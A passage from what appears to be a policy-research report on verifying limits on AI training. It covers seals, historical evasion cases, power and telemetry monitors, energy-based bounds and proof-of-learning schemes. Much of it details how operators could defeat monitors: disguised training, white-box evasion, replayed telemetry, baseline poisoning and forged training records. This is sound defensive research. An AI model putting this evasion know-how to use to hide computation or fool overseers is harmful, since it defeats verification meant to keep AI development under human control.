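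An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the cheater time to remove that evidence or fit a fresh copy of the seal. The team's more ambitious fix, Johnston's "anti-evidence" seal, instead stores a secret when the inspector installs it and erases the secret as soon as someone opens it. One prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of opening and a number that belongs to that minute. Only the inspectors know what the number should be, so a cheater who copies the device does not know which number it has to display.

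This is a sound use of secrecy, but it works only if the seal detects every opening, and the evidence for it comes from its inventors. Johnston himself expects that people will always find ways to defeat seals.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Software can also detect a test, as airport screeners sometimes did. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected emissions tests and switched the emission controls fully on only during them. The cars met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

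The first US notice of violation to Volkswagen covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015 (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). It applied to about 482,000 cars (Scientific American, *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*).

The factor of 40 is a maximum for pollution and does not measure detection probability. The laboratory test measures exhaust directly, so it would probably catch almost any car whose emission controls had simply failed, though there is no measured rate to confirm this. It did not catch the Volkswagens, which met the standards in every laboratory test. The company knew how to tell when regulators were measuring, so it did not have to find a flaw in the measuring instruments.

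Measurements taken outside the certification test exposed the cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted to a second engine setting meant only for certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. EPA then told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). EPA later added 2016 models to its list of affected cars, but this does not show how likely the new evaluations are to catch another attempt.

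### India's nuclear tests

Volkswagen could read the test procedure in advance, whereas India learned what its observers could see because they told it. Those observers were American intelligence agencies, not inspectors, and no treaty forbade India to test nuclear weapons underground, but India had the same interest in concealment as a cheater would.

In 1995, India began preparing a nuclear test at its Pokhran site (Clark, 2021, *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*). American satellites photographed the preparations, and the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the pictures to Indian officials and warned them of sanctions. According to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*, Wisner held the photographs tightly to his chest and would not leave them behind. India had scheduled the test for 19 December but did not go ahead.

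India surprised US intelligence by carrying out several nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, writes that the Indians had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and concealed their work at Pokhran far better. Even if Wisner kept the photographs, the Indian officials had seen which activities were visible from orbit.

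One detection before India adapted and one miss afterwards are too few to estimate a detection rate for either period. Late analysis also contributed to the miss. According to the National Security Archive, satellite images could have given early warning if analysts had examined them in time. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual at the site, so the analysts responsible for India were not on alert on the night when the first clear signs appeared. India's concealment may therefore have both hidden the earlier preparations and given the analysts no reason to hurry.

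*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that analysts tend to discount moves by other countries that seem irrational to them. India's new government had openly committed itself to nuclear weapons, which should have made analysts look harder. A commission led by retired admiral David Jeremiah recommended improvements, but Best found that officials were slow to carry out some of the most important ones.

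### Applying these cases to data centres

No protection in the four cases withstood informed testers who were free to choose their method. Protections that would withstand such testers may well exist. Failures make news more easily than successes, and agencies often keep both secret, so the four cases cannot show how often protections succeed.

The seal studies bear most directly on AI verification. The invented power monitor's 41% detection rate depended on the operator being unable to open the sealed box. Suppose that an operator who opens the box can hide any training run, and that inspectors notice the tampering only 25% of the time. A cheater would then open the box instead of disguising the run, and the worst-case detection probability would be at most 25%. Testers therefore have to attack the seals and the inspection routine as well as the software.

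Johnston, Warner and colleagues point out that this is harder under a treaty than in ordinary security. A bank owns its vault and faces a few criminals, whereas treaty inspectors face a government that has great resources, owns the building and usually has it to itself. Inspectors may even have to let the host's staff attach the seals while they watch. The operator of a data centre full of valuable chips would probably impose similar rules.

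Covert tests are harder to transfer. TSA can send role players through its own checkpoints, but a verifier cannot secretly run forbidden training on an operator's chips. Instead, it could borrow the idea of the projected X-ray images by inserting recordings from staged training runs into the data its analysts receive. Although still a static test, this would show whether the analysts notice an alarm and follow it up. Someone would have to reveal the test before they accused the operator.

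Staff interviews could be tested with volunteers, some hiding an invented project and others with nothing to hide, without telling the interviewers which were which. In an adaptive version, the liars would first study the interviewers' training manual and rehearse their stories. The test would measure both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, although volunteers have less to fear than employees whose government has ordered them to lie. The verifier's own people can also be a weak point. In 2005, Johnston, Warner and colleagues criticised the International Atomic Energy Agency for doing little or no background checking on its nuclear inspectors.

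The airport percentages do not carry over to data centres monitored under a treaty. Roth put the number of travellers at more than 1.8 million a day, and screeners have little time for each. A treaty, by contrast, might cover a limited number of large data centres and give analysts months of readings from each. A program that reads every record would also avoid the delay that hurt the American analysts in 1998. But identical copies of a program, unlike human screeners, share the same blind spots, so a disguise that works in one data centre is likely to work in the others.

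An operator who knows when the verifier measures could obey the rule only at those times, as Volkswagen did. Continuous monitoring or inspections at random times would make this harder. So would a second kind of measurement that the operator does not expect. Outsiders are less likely to provide one than they were in the Volkswagen case, because anyone can measure a car's exhaust on a public road, but researchers need the operator's permission to enter a data centre.

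A verifier that detects a violation will also face Wisner's problem. Other governments will want proof before they impose sanctions, and the operator may learn from that proof which traces to hide next time. The verifier can limit what the operator learns by using an alarm only as a reason to inspect. If it also inspects some sites at random, the operator cannot be sure there was an alarm.

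## Detecting hidden AI training from power and telemetry

The three teams that tested monitors for hidden AI training in 2026 took their readings in different places. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the chip's own readings; Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp used a probe on a chip's power cable; and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter for a whole data centre. All three monitors did about equally well on undisguised work, but disguises lowered their detection rates by very different amounts. The first two teams also hardened their detectors by retraining or changing them after seeing disguises that worked.

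| | Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Gargiulo (September) | Kimpson and colleagues (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | About one a second, from inside the chip | Ten million a second, from the power cable | 20 a second, from a simulated meter |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | Simulated five-minute and day-long records |
| Undisguised work | 97.6% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected |
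| Lowest detection rate for a disguise, before hardening | 0% | 30–74% | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Lowest detection rate for an unfamiliar disguise, after hardening | 43% | 48–88% | No hardening |

### Where training shows up

Each training step ends with an update that moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so power draw dips briefly. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo found almost all of the variation in power below 20,000 cycles a second. Taking 1/256 as many readings lowered accuracy only from 97% to 95%, so a much slower instrument might do nearly as well.

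The regular rhythm of training in power draw is much stronger when many chips work together. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each step, and power draw drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. On a single real chip, the rhythm changed power draw by only about 0.4%. A meter on the building's supply is therefore best suited to large training runs, while a probe on one cable can pick up the update.

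The intensity of the work is not enough to identify training. A model reading a long prompt does a lot of arithmetic in a short time, much as it does in training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Their classifier therefore separates training from inference by how readings change over time, and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use.

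An operator can rearrange these traces but has trouble removing them. Training needs extra energy, so a cheater has to spread that energy out or train less. However, a power meter cannot show how much of the energy went into declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation this limitation allows.

### Five rounds of evasion and hardening

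Rahman and Tajdari collected their runs on machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre chips. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It first separates AI work from other computing, then training from inference.

The researchers first tested the classifier on undisguised workloads. They left out one kind of workload at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one. Its average accuracy was 97.6%. They then disguised training runs in three ways, each of which changed how busy the chip was or when it was busy. The same classifier detected 6% of the runs with the first disguise, 11% with the second and 96% with the third. The first two disguises were simple and were devised without access to the classifier's internals.

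Rahman and Tajdari hardened the classifier, devised new disguises, and repeated this until they had completed five rounds with twenty families of strategies:

| Round | General class of disguise | Classifier never hardened | Classifier from the previous round | Classifier hardened on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
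| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work across chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Using inside knowledge of the classifier | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column comes from held-out-strategy tests, in which the makers train the detector on every disguise but one, then test it on the one they left out. Once a disguise was in the training data, the detector caught it every time in all five rounds.

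During the first four rounds, the lowest rate in the last column rose from 59% to 98%. This is the study's best evidence that hardening works, because the classifier got better at detecting disguises that were not in its training data, evidently by learning something the disguises had in common.

In the fifth round, the evaders used white-box strategies, which means they could examine the internals of the classifier from round four. That classifier had detected at least 98% of unfamiliar disguises, but their most successful strategy escaped it 94% of the time.

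Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It would be more likely under a treaty that let operators inspect the monitoring equipment. After another round of hardening, the classifier detected 87% of white-box runs that fully retrained a model. It detected 43% of those that used lightweight fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of an existing model and leaves a fainter trace.

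Even the 43% comes from evaders who had studied the newest classifier's predecessor. Nobody then attacked the hardened version with full knowledge of it. The worst-case detection probability is therefore at most 6% for the round-four classifier and at most 43% for the round-five one, if the disguises are practical for a cheater. Rahman and Tajdari ask for more white-box rounds to find out whether the classifier eventually becomes resistant or whether an evader with inside knowledge can always defeat it.

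Inside knowledge of the older version may not explain much of the 43% detection rate. The third round's strategies mixed ordinary training with inference and used no inside knowledge, and the hardest family among them also had a held-out detection rate of 87%. The lower rate came with the switch to lightweight fine-tuning, which was also the hardest case for Gargiulo's detector.

### What the 98.2% covers

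Rahman and Tajdari's headline accuracy of 98.2% combines disguised and undisguised work. They calculated it from 26,496 overlapping thirty-second stretches of telemetry, taken from all 1,396 runs with at least five readings. They divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four.

Each run's data stayed in one group, so the classifier never trained on the run it was classifying. But the groups were random, so it had usually trained on other runs with the same disguise. The 98.2% therefore applies to familiar disguises, in the proportions Rahman and Tajdari happened to record.

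This figure is higher than the average for strategies that the classifier had not trained on, although Gargiulo describes it as that average. The held-out rates for the twenty families average about 92%, or about 95% without the two white-box families.

### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage because training needs extra energy and unfamiliar disguises rarely worked after hardening. Across the 14 single-chip families without inside knowledge, the average evasion rate in held-out tests was 6.2%.

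Their case is strongest for training on several chips, which matters most because nobody trains a leading model on a single chip. The chips have to exchange data throughout the run, and this traffic gives the classifier more evidence. In held-out tests, it detected between 99.6% and 100% of the runs in each of the four multi-chip families.

However, all four families are multi-chip versions of two ideas from the third round, so holding one out still left similar disguises in the training data. None of them used inside knowledge of the classifier, and the machines had at most eight chips. Still, a classifier that had never trained on any disguise detected 72% to 100% of the multi-chip runs, compared with 52% to 60% of the single-chip runs based on the same two ideas. Training on several chips seems harder to hide, but this study doesn't show how much harder it is for a cheater who knows how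 the classifier works.

A disguise can also leave traces in measurements the evader did not think to disguise. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the machine drew about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI work, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. This extra power showed up on the cheap wall meter but not in the chip's telemetry.

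All the detection rates depend on honest telemetry. The operator's software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from real inference while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this, that the data is signed on its way to the verifier, and that a safeguard stops the operator from replacing the monitoring program. They built their disguises with standard AI software and did not test what an evader could do by reprogramming the chips at a lower level.

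### A probe on the power cable

An external probe avoids the problem of forged telemetry because the verifier owns the probe. Gargiulo recorded a single NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A random forest classified each five-second recording as training, inference or non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on AI models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

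Gargiulo then tested four ways of making training look like inference:

| General class of disguise | Running time compared with undisguised training | Detected before hardening | Detected after hardening on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 1.4–2.3 times | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 1.6–1.7 times | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 1.9–2.3 times | 80–100% | 99–100% |
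| Mixing lightweight fine-tuning with inference | 1.5–3.3 times | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The running times come from measurements on four of the models. The detection ranges show statistical uncertainty. For the last disguise, the average detection rate across models like these 17 plausibly lies between 30% and 74% before hardening, and between 48% and 88% afterwards. These ranges overlap a lot, so hardening on the other three disguises may have helped only a little.

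Gargiulo then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. The main classifier averages over the whole recording, and an update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so the dip is easily lost in the average. The rule finds the deepest dip and checks whether its frequencies match those of an update. With the rule, the hardened detector found between 98% and 100% of the disguised runs.

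Gargiulo designed the rule behind this higher figure to catch the last disguise after the classifier had missed it, so the figure is not a held-out result, even though the recordings of that disguise stayed out of the classifier's training data. The rule has a good physical basis, because a model cannot learn without updates. But an update need not produce this particular dip, and none of the four disguises was a response to the rule. Gargiulo presents the four as initial insights, not a comprehensive test, and published the recordings so that others can develop stronger disguises.

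Gargiulo set the rule's threshold just high enough to flag none of the honest recordings in the collection. The rule therefore adds no false alarms on those recordings, and measuring how many it would add in practice requires new recordings.

Each training recording contained at least one complete update. A verifier could not count on this, because large models can take longer than five seconds per step and an operator would not time its steps to suit the verifier. Longer recordings would largely solve this problem. The experiments also involved only one chip, and putting a probe on every chip would require access to each server and protection against tampering.

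### A meter for the whole building

A meter on the main supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The method searches for a rhythm that may speed up or slow down, as a real training run's does when chips overheat or network links become congested.

The program splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for the path through the frames that maximises

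*V* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*(*j*, *k*(*j*)) − Σ |*k*(*j*) − *k*(*j* − 1)|],

where *N* is the number of frames, *k*(*j*) is the frequency band chosen in frame *j*, and *L* is the logarithm of how far that band stands out from a typical one. The second sum runs over the steps between neighbouring frames and penalises jumps in frequency. A training rhythm produces a bright path with few jumps. Random fluctuations in inference can be bright too, but connecting them takes many jumps.

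At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a simple search for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The tracking program detected at least 96% even with the largest drift, but it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

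Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who knows the detection program, its threshold and the meter. They tried eight classes of disguise in 46 settings, and the program detected at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. Irregular timing hid at most 24% of five-minute windows, in a setting that made training take 2.6 times as long. Only varying the amount of work in each step hid most of the windows.

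They tried two versions of this disguise. Neither slowed the chips down, but both made training less efficient. If *B* is the amount of data in a step and *N* measures how noisy the training signal is, a step achieves roughly

*B* / (*B* + *N*)

of the progress that unlimited data would allow. With *N* at about 14 units, as in their experiment, a step on 8 units achieves 36% and a step on 64 units achieves 82%. The operator does eight times the work for 2.3 times the progress, so large steps waste computing power.

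The first version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more computation to train a small language model to the same standard. The second hid 73% of windows and needed only 93% more computation, or 81% with better settings. This improvement on both measures suggests that a longer search could find an even better version. A more thorough form of the tracking program raised the detection rate for the second version only from 28% to 36%, so a shortcut in the detector does not fully explain the weakness.

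A training run lasts far longer than five minutes, so the verifier can improve detection by observing for longer. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the program caught all 200 runs with the first version within six hours. With the second version, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The five-minute windows of a run resemble one another, so they are not independent chances to detect it. For 25 of the 200 runs with the second version, the evidence did not accumulate at all, and this test would not have flagged them however long the verifier observed.

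The 87% is also an average over runs with different rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues drew each run's rate at random, and the program was least reliable at rates in about two-fifths of the range. If all 26 missed runs came from there, it caught only about two-thirds of the runs at those rates. A cheater who knew this would try to train at one of them, though model size and hardware might prevent it. The worst-case detection probability for this disguise is therefore probably well below 87%.

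False alarms could be a bigger problem than the simulation suggests. Kimpson and colleagues tested three other classifiers on simulated power data from five kinds of work that resembled training but did not train a model, including inference with regular bursts of requests. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of these records as training. A data centre that regularly did such work would set off false alarms far more often than the chosen false-alarm rate implies.

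The study also leaves out energy storage. A battery that charged when the chips used little power and discharged when they used a lot could keep the meter reading flat, and data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could respond by placing a second meter between the battery and the chips.

### Whether a cheater can afford to hide

In the experiments where researchers measured the overhead, the most successful disguises made training take about 1.5 to 3.3 times as much time or computation. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this much overhead makes evasion unviable for the largest models. That may well be true for a company that has to recover its costs.

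A government, however, might accept the extra cost of hiding a training run. The hypothetical operator in the power-monitor example has 1,000 chips and can train a forbidden model in 29 days for about $2.1 million. With 93% more computation, the run would take 56 days and cost about $4 million, well within the 90-day deadline. Even if the model cost $1 billion to train openly, a government that considered it vital to national security might pay another $930 million to hide the training. But the longer run would give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to find it.

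The 93% comes from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on a single chip. By the formula above, uneven steps waste less when the training signal is noisier, so the waste could be quite different for a large model. Gargiulo's models had 4 to 21 billion parameters but also ran on one chip.

Which disguises a verifier needs to detect also depends on what the rule forbids. Lightweight fine-tuning hidden among inference had the lowest detection rate in both hardware studies after hardening. But it adapts an existing model, so it is poorly suited to training a powerful new one from scratch. A verifier enforcing only a ban on large new training runs could reasonably leave it out of the threat model. If the treaty also restricted adapting existing models, this would be the first disguise to worry about.

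### The limits of held-out strategies

The white-box results show that a detector has more difficulty with disguises left out of its training data than with familiar ones. New hardware and new AI models were much less of a problem. When Rahman and Tajdari left out a chip model instead of a disguise, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. Gargiulo's detector found 86% to 100% of the most difficult disguised runs when the AI model was unfamiliar but the disguise was familiar.

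A held-out disguise is still a poor substitute for a new one, because the same people devised it and the disguises used in training. They have read the same papers, use the same software and give up on the same difficult ideas. A cheater may invent a disguise that none of them considered, and no way of splitting their collection into training and test sets will show how well the detector would work against it.

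The makers can also learn from a disguise without training the detector on it. In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari added measurements to their classifier in response to an evader's trick, so they had already seen what the detector would face in that round's held-out tests. The same objection applies to Gargiulo's rule for updates. For a clean test, someone outside the team would have to keep a set of disguises secret until the makers had frozen the detector.

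Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to this by running Gargiulo's two published classifiers on new recordings of the same type of chip. In three of the new runs, training shared the chip with declared inference, a disguise not among Gargiulo's four. The classifier trained without disguises missed one of these runs completely. The hardened classifier caught all three, but it also flagged every recording of the chip honestly processing prompts. It had trained on many examples of this work, because Gargiulo's inference recordings consist of it. Kimpson's equipment took far fewer readings per second, which may explain part of the failure, but equipment would also vary under a treaty.

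### Checking for declared work instead

Kimpson also tried a method that needs no examples of disguised training. The verifier records the activity that the operator has declared, such as answering users' requests or sitting idle, and fits a detector to those recordings alone. The detector flags anything sufficiently different. To evade it, an operator has to make hidden training look like the specific activity they declared, which is harder than making it look like something other than training.

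On one chip, this detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in each of five classes of disguise. Kimpson also ran it continuously on recordings in which training alternated with inference. It caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are static results, since nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. They do not include lightweight fine-tuning mixed with inference, which had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. The margin was also thin. The alarm threshold was 0.629 on the detector's scale, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658. An operator with a copy of the detector would know how much further to lower the score to avoid an alarm.

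The operator could also interfere with the recordings of declared work. If the verifier forgets to record a declared activity, the mistake soon becomes obvious. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Training during the recording session is more dangerous because it can raise the threshold without causing any alarms. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero.

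The verifier can look for this sabotage by running some training and checking that the detector flags it. But ordinary training would not have exposed the sabotage here, since the detector still flagged more than 99% of it. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with training that resembles declared work as closely as a cheater's would, so the verifier still needs good disguises.

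## Guarantees that cover every strategy

All the detection rates so far depend on disguises that somebody thought of and tried. A proof instead gives a limit for every strategy that fits its stated assumptions, including strategies nobody has invented yet.

Randomly re-running an operator's records is a small example of such a guarantee. The chance of catching a false record depends only on how many records are false and how many the verifier checks, not on which records the operator falsifies or how. This assumes that the operator cannot predict which records will be drawn and that re-running a false record always exposes it.

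### Proofs from below, attacks from above

A proof and an attack limit the worst-case detection probability from opposite sides:

proven minimum ≤ worst-case detection probability ≤ lowest rate against any feasible attack so far.

Suppose a proof guarantees a detection probability of at least 50%, and the monitor catches the best disguise found so far 70% of the time. The worst-case detection probability is then between 50% and 70%. This range narrows when someone finds a better disguise or proves a higher minimum. If the monitor catches an attack less than 50% of the time, either the attack violates one of the proof's assumptions or the proof is wrong.

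In the game with two sites and one inspector, the upper and lower limits on detection probability are both one half. But for most monitors, nobody has proved a guarantee that covers every strategy, so the lower limit is zero.

The bounds are reversed when the question is how much a cheater can hide. A proof sets an upper limit on what any cheater could hide, and a successful attack shows an amount that at least one cheater can hide.

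### How much work an energy reading can hide

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues analyse a method that uses only the total energy, unlike their training detector, which looks for a rhythm. The method is meant to establish how much computation took place, whatever its purpose. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the operator did all the declared work. The operator controls everything else.

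Total energy limits total computation only loosely, because the energy per operation varies widely. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference comes from the number format, since arithmetic on 32-bit numbers takes about 13 times as much energy as arithmetic on 8-bit ones. Multiplying other values can also take nearly twice as much energy as multiplying zeros, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and zeros switch few of them. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use what it saves for something else.

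Kimpson and colleagues call the room for cheating *β*:

*β* = most hidden work the meter cannot rule out / most declared-format work the machine could do in the same time.

If *β* is 0.5, an operator might hide as much work as half the machine could do at full speed.

The total energy has three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead,

where the overhead includes cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the total is higher than honest work could explain. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, and let each cost between *a* and *b*. Let *S* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead, and *c* the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The number of hidden operations *H* is then at most

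*H* = [(*b* − *a*) × *D* + *S*] / *c*.

The expression in square brackets is the energy the operator can save without making the total look suspicious. Dividing it by the energy each hidden operation uses gives the number of hidden operations the operator can run with those savings.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. If the machine can do *M* declared operations in the period, and hidden operations run *g* times as fast, *H* cannot exceed *g* × (*M* − *D*). The smaller of the two limits applies.

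Suppose a machine can do 100 units of declared work a day. Each unit uses between 1 and 2 joules, and the overhead can vary by 10 joules. Hidden work uses half a joule per unit and runs twice as fast. If the operator declares 40 units, honest work could use up to 80 joules. Doing it with 40 joules saves 40, and keeping the overhead low saves another 10. These 50 joules are enough for 100 units of hidden work.

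| Declared work | Hidden work the energy allows | Hidden work the time allows | Most the operator can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 180 | 40 |
| 40 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 45 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 80 | 180 | 40 | 40 |

A cheater who declares very little work has too little energy use to conceal hidden work, while declaring a lot doesn't leave enough time for it. The cheater does best by declaring 45 units, which makes *β* equal to 1.1. The value can exceed 1 because the hidden work runs faster than the declared work.

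### From 1.16 to 0.059

The real figures for the A100 are close to these round numbers. Declared work in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden 8-bit work used at least 0.51. The worst case is a *β* of 1.16, when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. This already assumes the verifier can check the number format of the declared work.

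The upper limit of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the least energy-intensive hidden work and the lowest overhead, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve all three together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to cheat the verifier. They compared two ten-second runs on an A100. In the honest run, the chip did its declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, then sat idle. In the dishonest run, it did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy and filled the remaining time with hidden 8-bit work. The energy totals were close enough that the verifier would have accepted both, but the second run hid 0.41 of a machine. The true worst-case *β* for this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16. At the level of declared work used in the experiment, about 22% of capacity, the range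 narrows to between 0.41 and 0.72.

The 0.41 figure overstates how much useful training an operator could hide. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, whereas operations in layers of a real language model use at least 2.5. At 2.5 picojoules per operation, the same energy would have been enough for roughly 0.09 of a machine.

The upper limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more:

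| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the row above | Upper limit on *β* |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work should cost, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, because higher speeds come with higher voltages, which increase the energy used per operation. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and without one *β* stays at about 1. The limit of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's hardware using nearly the same energy as the operator's. If the two differed as much as chips from different manufacturers might, the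 limit would be about 0.54. The step to 0.071 relies on measurements of only two versions of one layer, and a cheater who found a way to do useful work with less energy would escape this limit.

The hidden work would probably use a 16-bit format, because training a leading model in 8-bit integers is hardly practical. This assumption may be easier to defend, and it alone lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

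Even a small *β* can allow enough hidden computation across many chips to train a forbidden model. If an operator hid as much as the limit allows on each chip in a hall of 1,000 A100s, 10²⁴ operations would take about 32 days at a *β* of 1.16 and 21 months at 0.059. With 10,000 chips, they would take nine weeks at the lower *β*. These are rough estimates, because Kimpson and colleagues derive limits for a single chip and leave open how to extend them to a whole facility.

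The formula is proven, but its inputs were measured on one type of chip, using the chip's own energy counter rather than an external meter. The analysis assumes that the operator controls the clock speed, but in the experiments the chip set it automatically and it hardly varied. An operator with full control could make the energy used by declared work vary more, so the true upper limit may be higher than 1.16.

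### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The energy limit assumes that the operator did the declared work. An operator could instead declare a month of permitted training, do none of it and use the chips for a forbidden model. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the permitted training took place.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record meant to provide such evidence. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check outsourced training. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals and notes which data it used between saves. A verifier can then take one saved version, repeat the next few training steps and compare the result with the next saved version. Rounding in the chips makes small differences unavoidable, so the verifier accepts any difference below a threshold. To save time, it repeats only the steps that changed the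 model most in each pass through the data.

The forger in this scheme has stolen a finished model and wants to forge a record of its training with less computation than the training took. Jia and colleagues considered forgers who work backwards from the finished model and forgers who work forwards, for example by joining two genuine records. Joining records left a large jump, which the verifier would find. They argued that working backwards would take at least as much computation as training, but they could not prove this and called it a conjecture.

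Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported a forgery that fitted neither family. They made up a series of saved versions of the model, each differing from the next by less than the threshold. Then they altered the training pictures, too slightly for people to see, until training on them barely changed the model. When the verifier repeated a step, the model therefore stayed close enough to the next saved version to pass. On one collection of small photographs, the forgery took less computation than honest training and passed verification when its record had between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, compared with 78,000 in the honest record.

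Fang and colleagues (2022), a team that included Jia and several other inventors of the scheme, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it was insecure but found fault with Zhang's attacks. One method did not work for them at all, and they point out that Zhang's team had not got it to work either. Another worked only against a weakened version of the scheme. In one experiment, Zhang's team had allowed 100 training steps between saved versions and a difference of 10%, although the verifier, not the forger, chooses these settings. When Fang and colleagues made both settings about ten times as strict, the attack failed, so its success against the weakened version cannot serve as an upper limit for the real one.

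Fang and colleagues then found a simpler forgery that works at any setting. The learning rate determines how far a training step moves the model. If the forger declares a learning rate close to zero, training on any data, even random data, will leave the model almost unchanged. The forger only has to draw a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen model and save versions along it. This forgery requires no training, and it passed even when the verifier repeated every step. The forger can always meet a stricter threshold by taking smaller steps, but honest records would start to fail.

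A second forgery exploited the verifier's shortcut of repeating only the largest changes in each pass through the data. If the verifier repeats five, the forger can make five large genuine changes and invent the rest.

Fang and colleagues stopped all the forgeries known at the time by making the threshold depend on the size of each step. This was a static result, since nobody had designed those forgeries to defeat the new threshold. A proof covering every strategy would require settling the open question in learning theory of whether knowing the finished model reduces the computation needed to find a valid path of training steps to it.

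### Training records since 2022

Researchers keep proposing new schemes. *PoTS* (2025) checks each step during training to catch a trainer who plants hidden behaviour in a model. It still needs a threshold, based on how much honest training runs vary. The newer proposals, *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (2026), both cite the original scheme and the 2022 forgeries.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee for every strategy. Each training step adds a signed entry to a record, with fingerprints of the model, the data and the internal state of the training program. The system repeats randomly chosen steps as training proceeds. Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with a given number of false steps passes. For a model with 2 billion parameters, their system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

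That takes far less compute than a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Liu and Sharma report that one zero-knowledge method takes up to a second per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters.

In the practical version, a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own computer signs the entries. The low overhead depends on Liu and Sharma's extra assumption that the trainer cannot forge those signatures. A government that unscrambled the program could sign a false record. Even a perfect record of one training run does not rule out a second run on other chips.

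### Re-running work to the last bit

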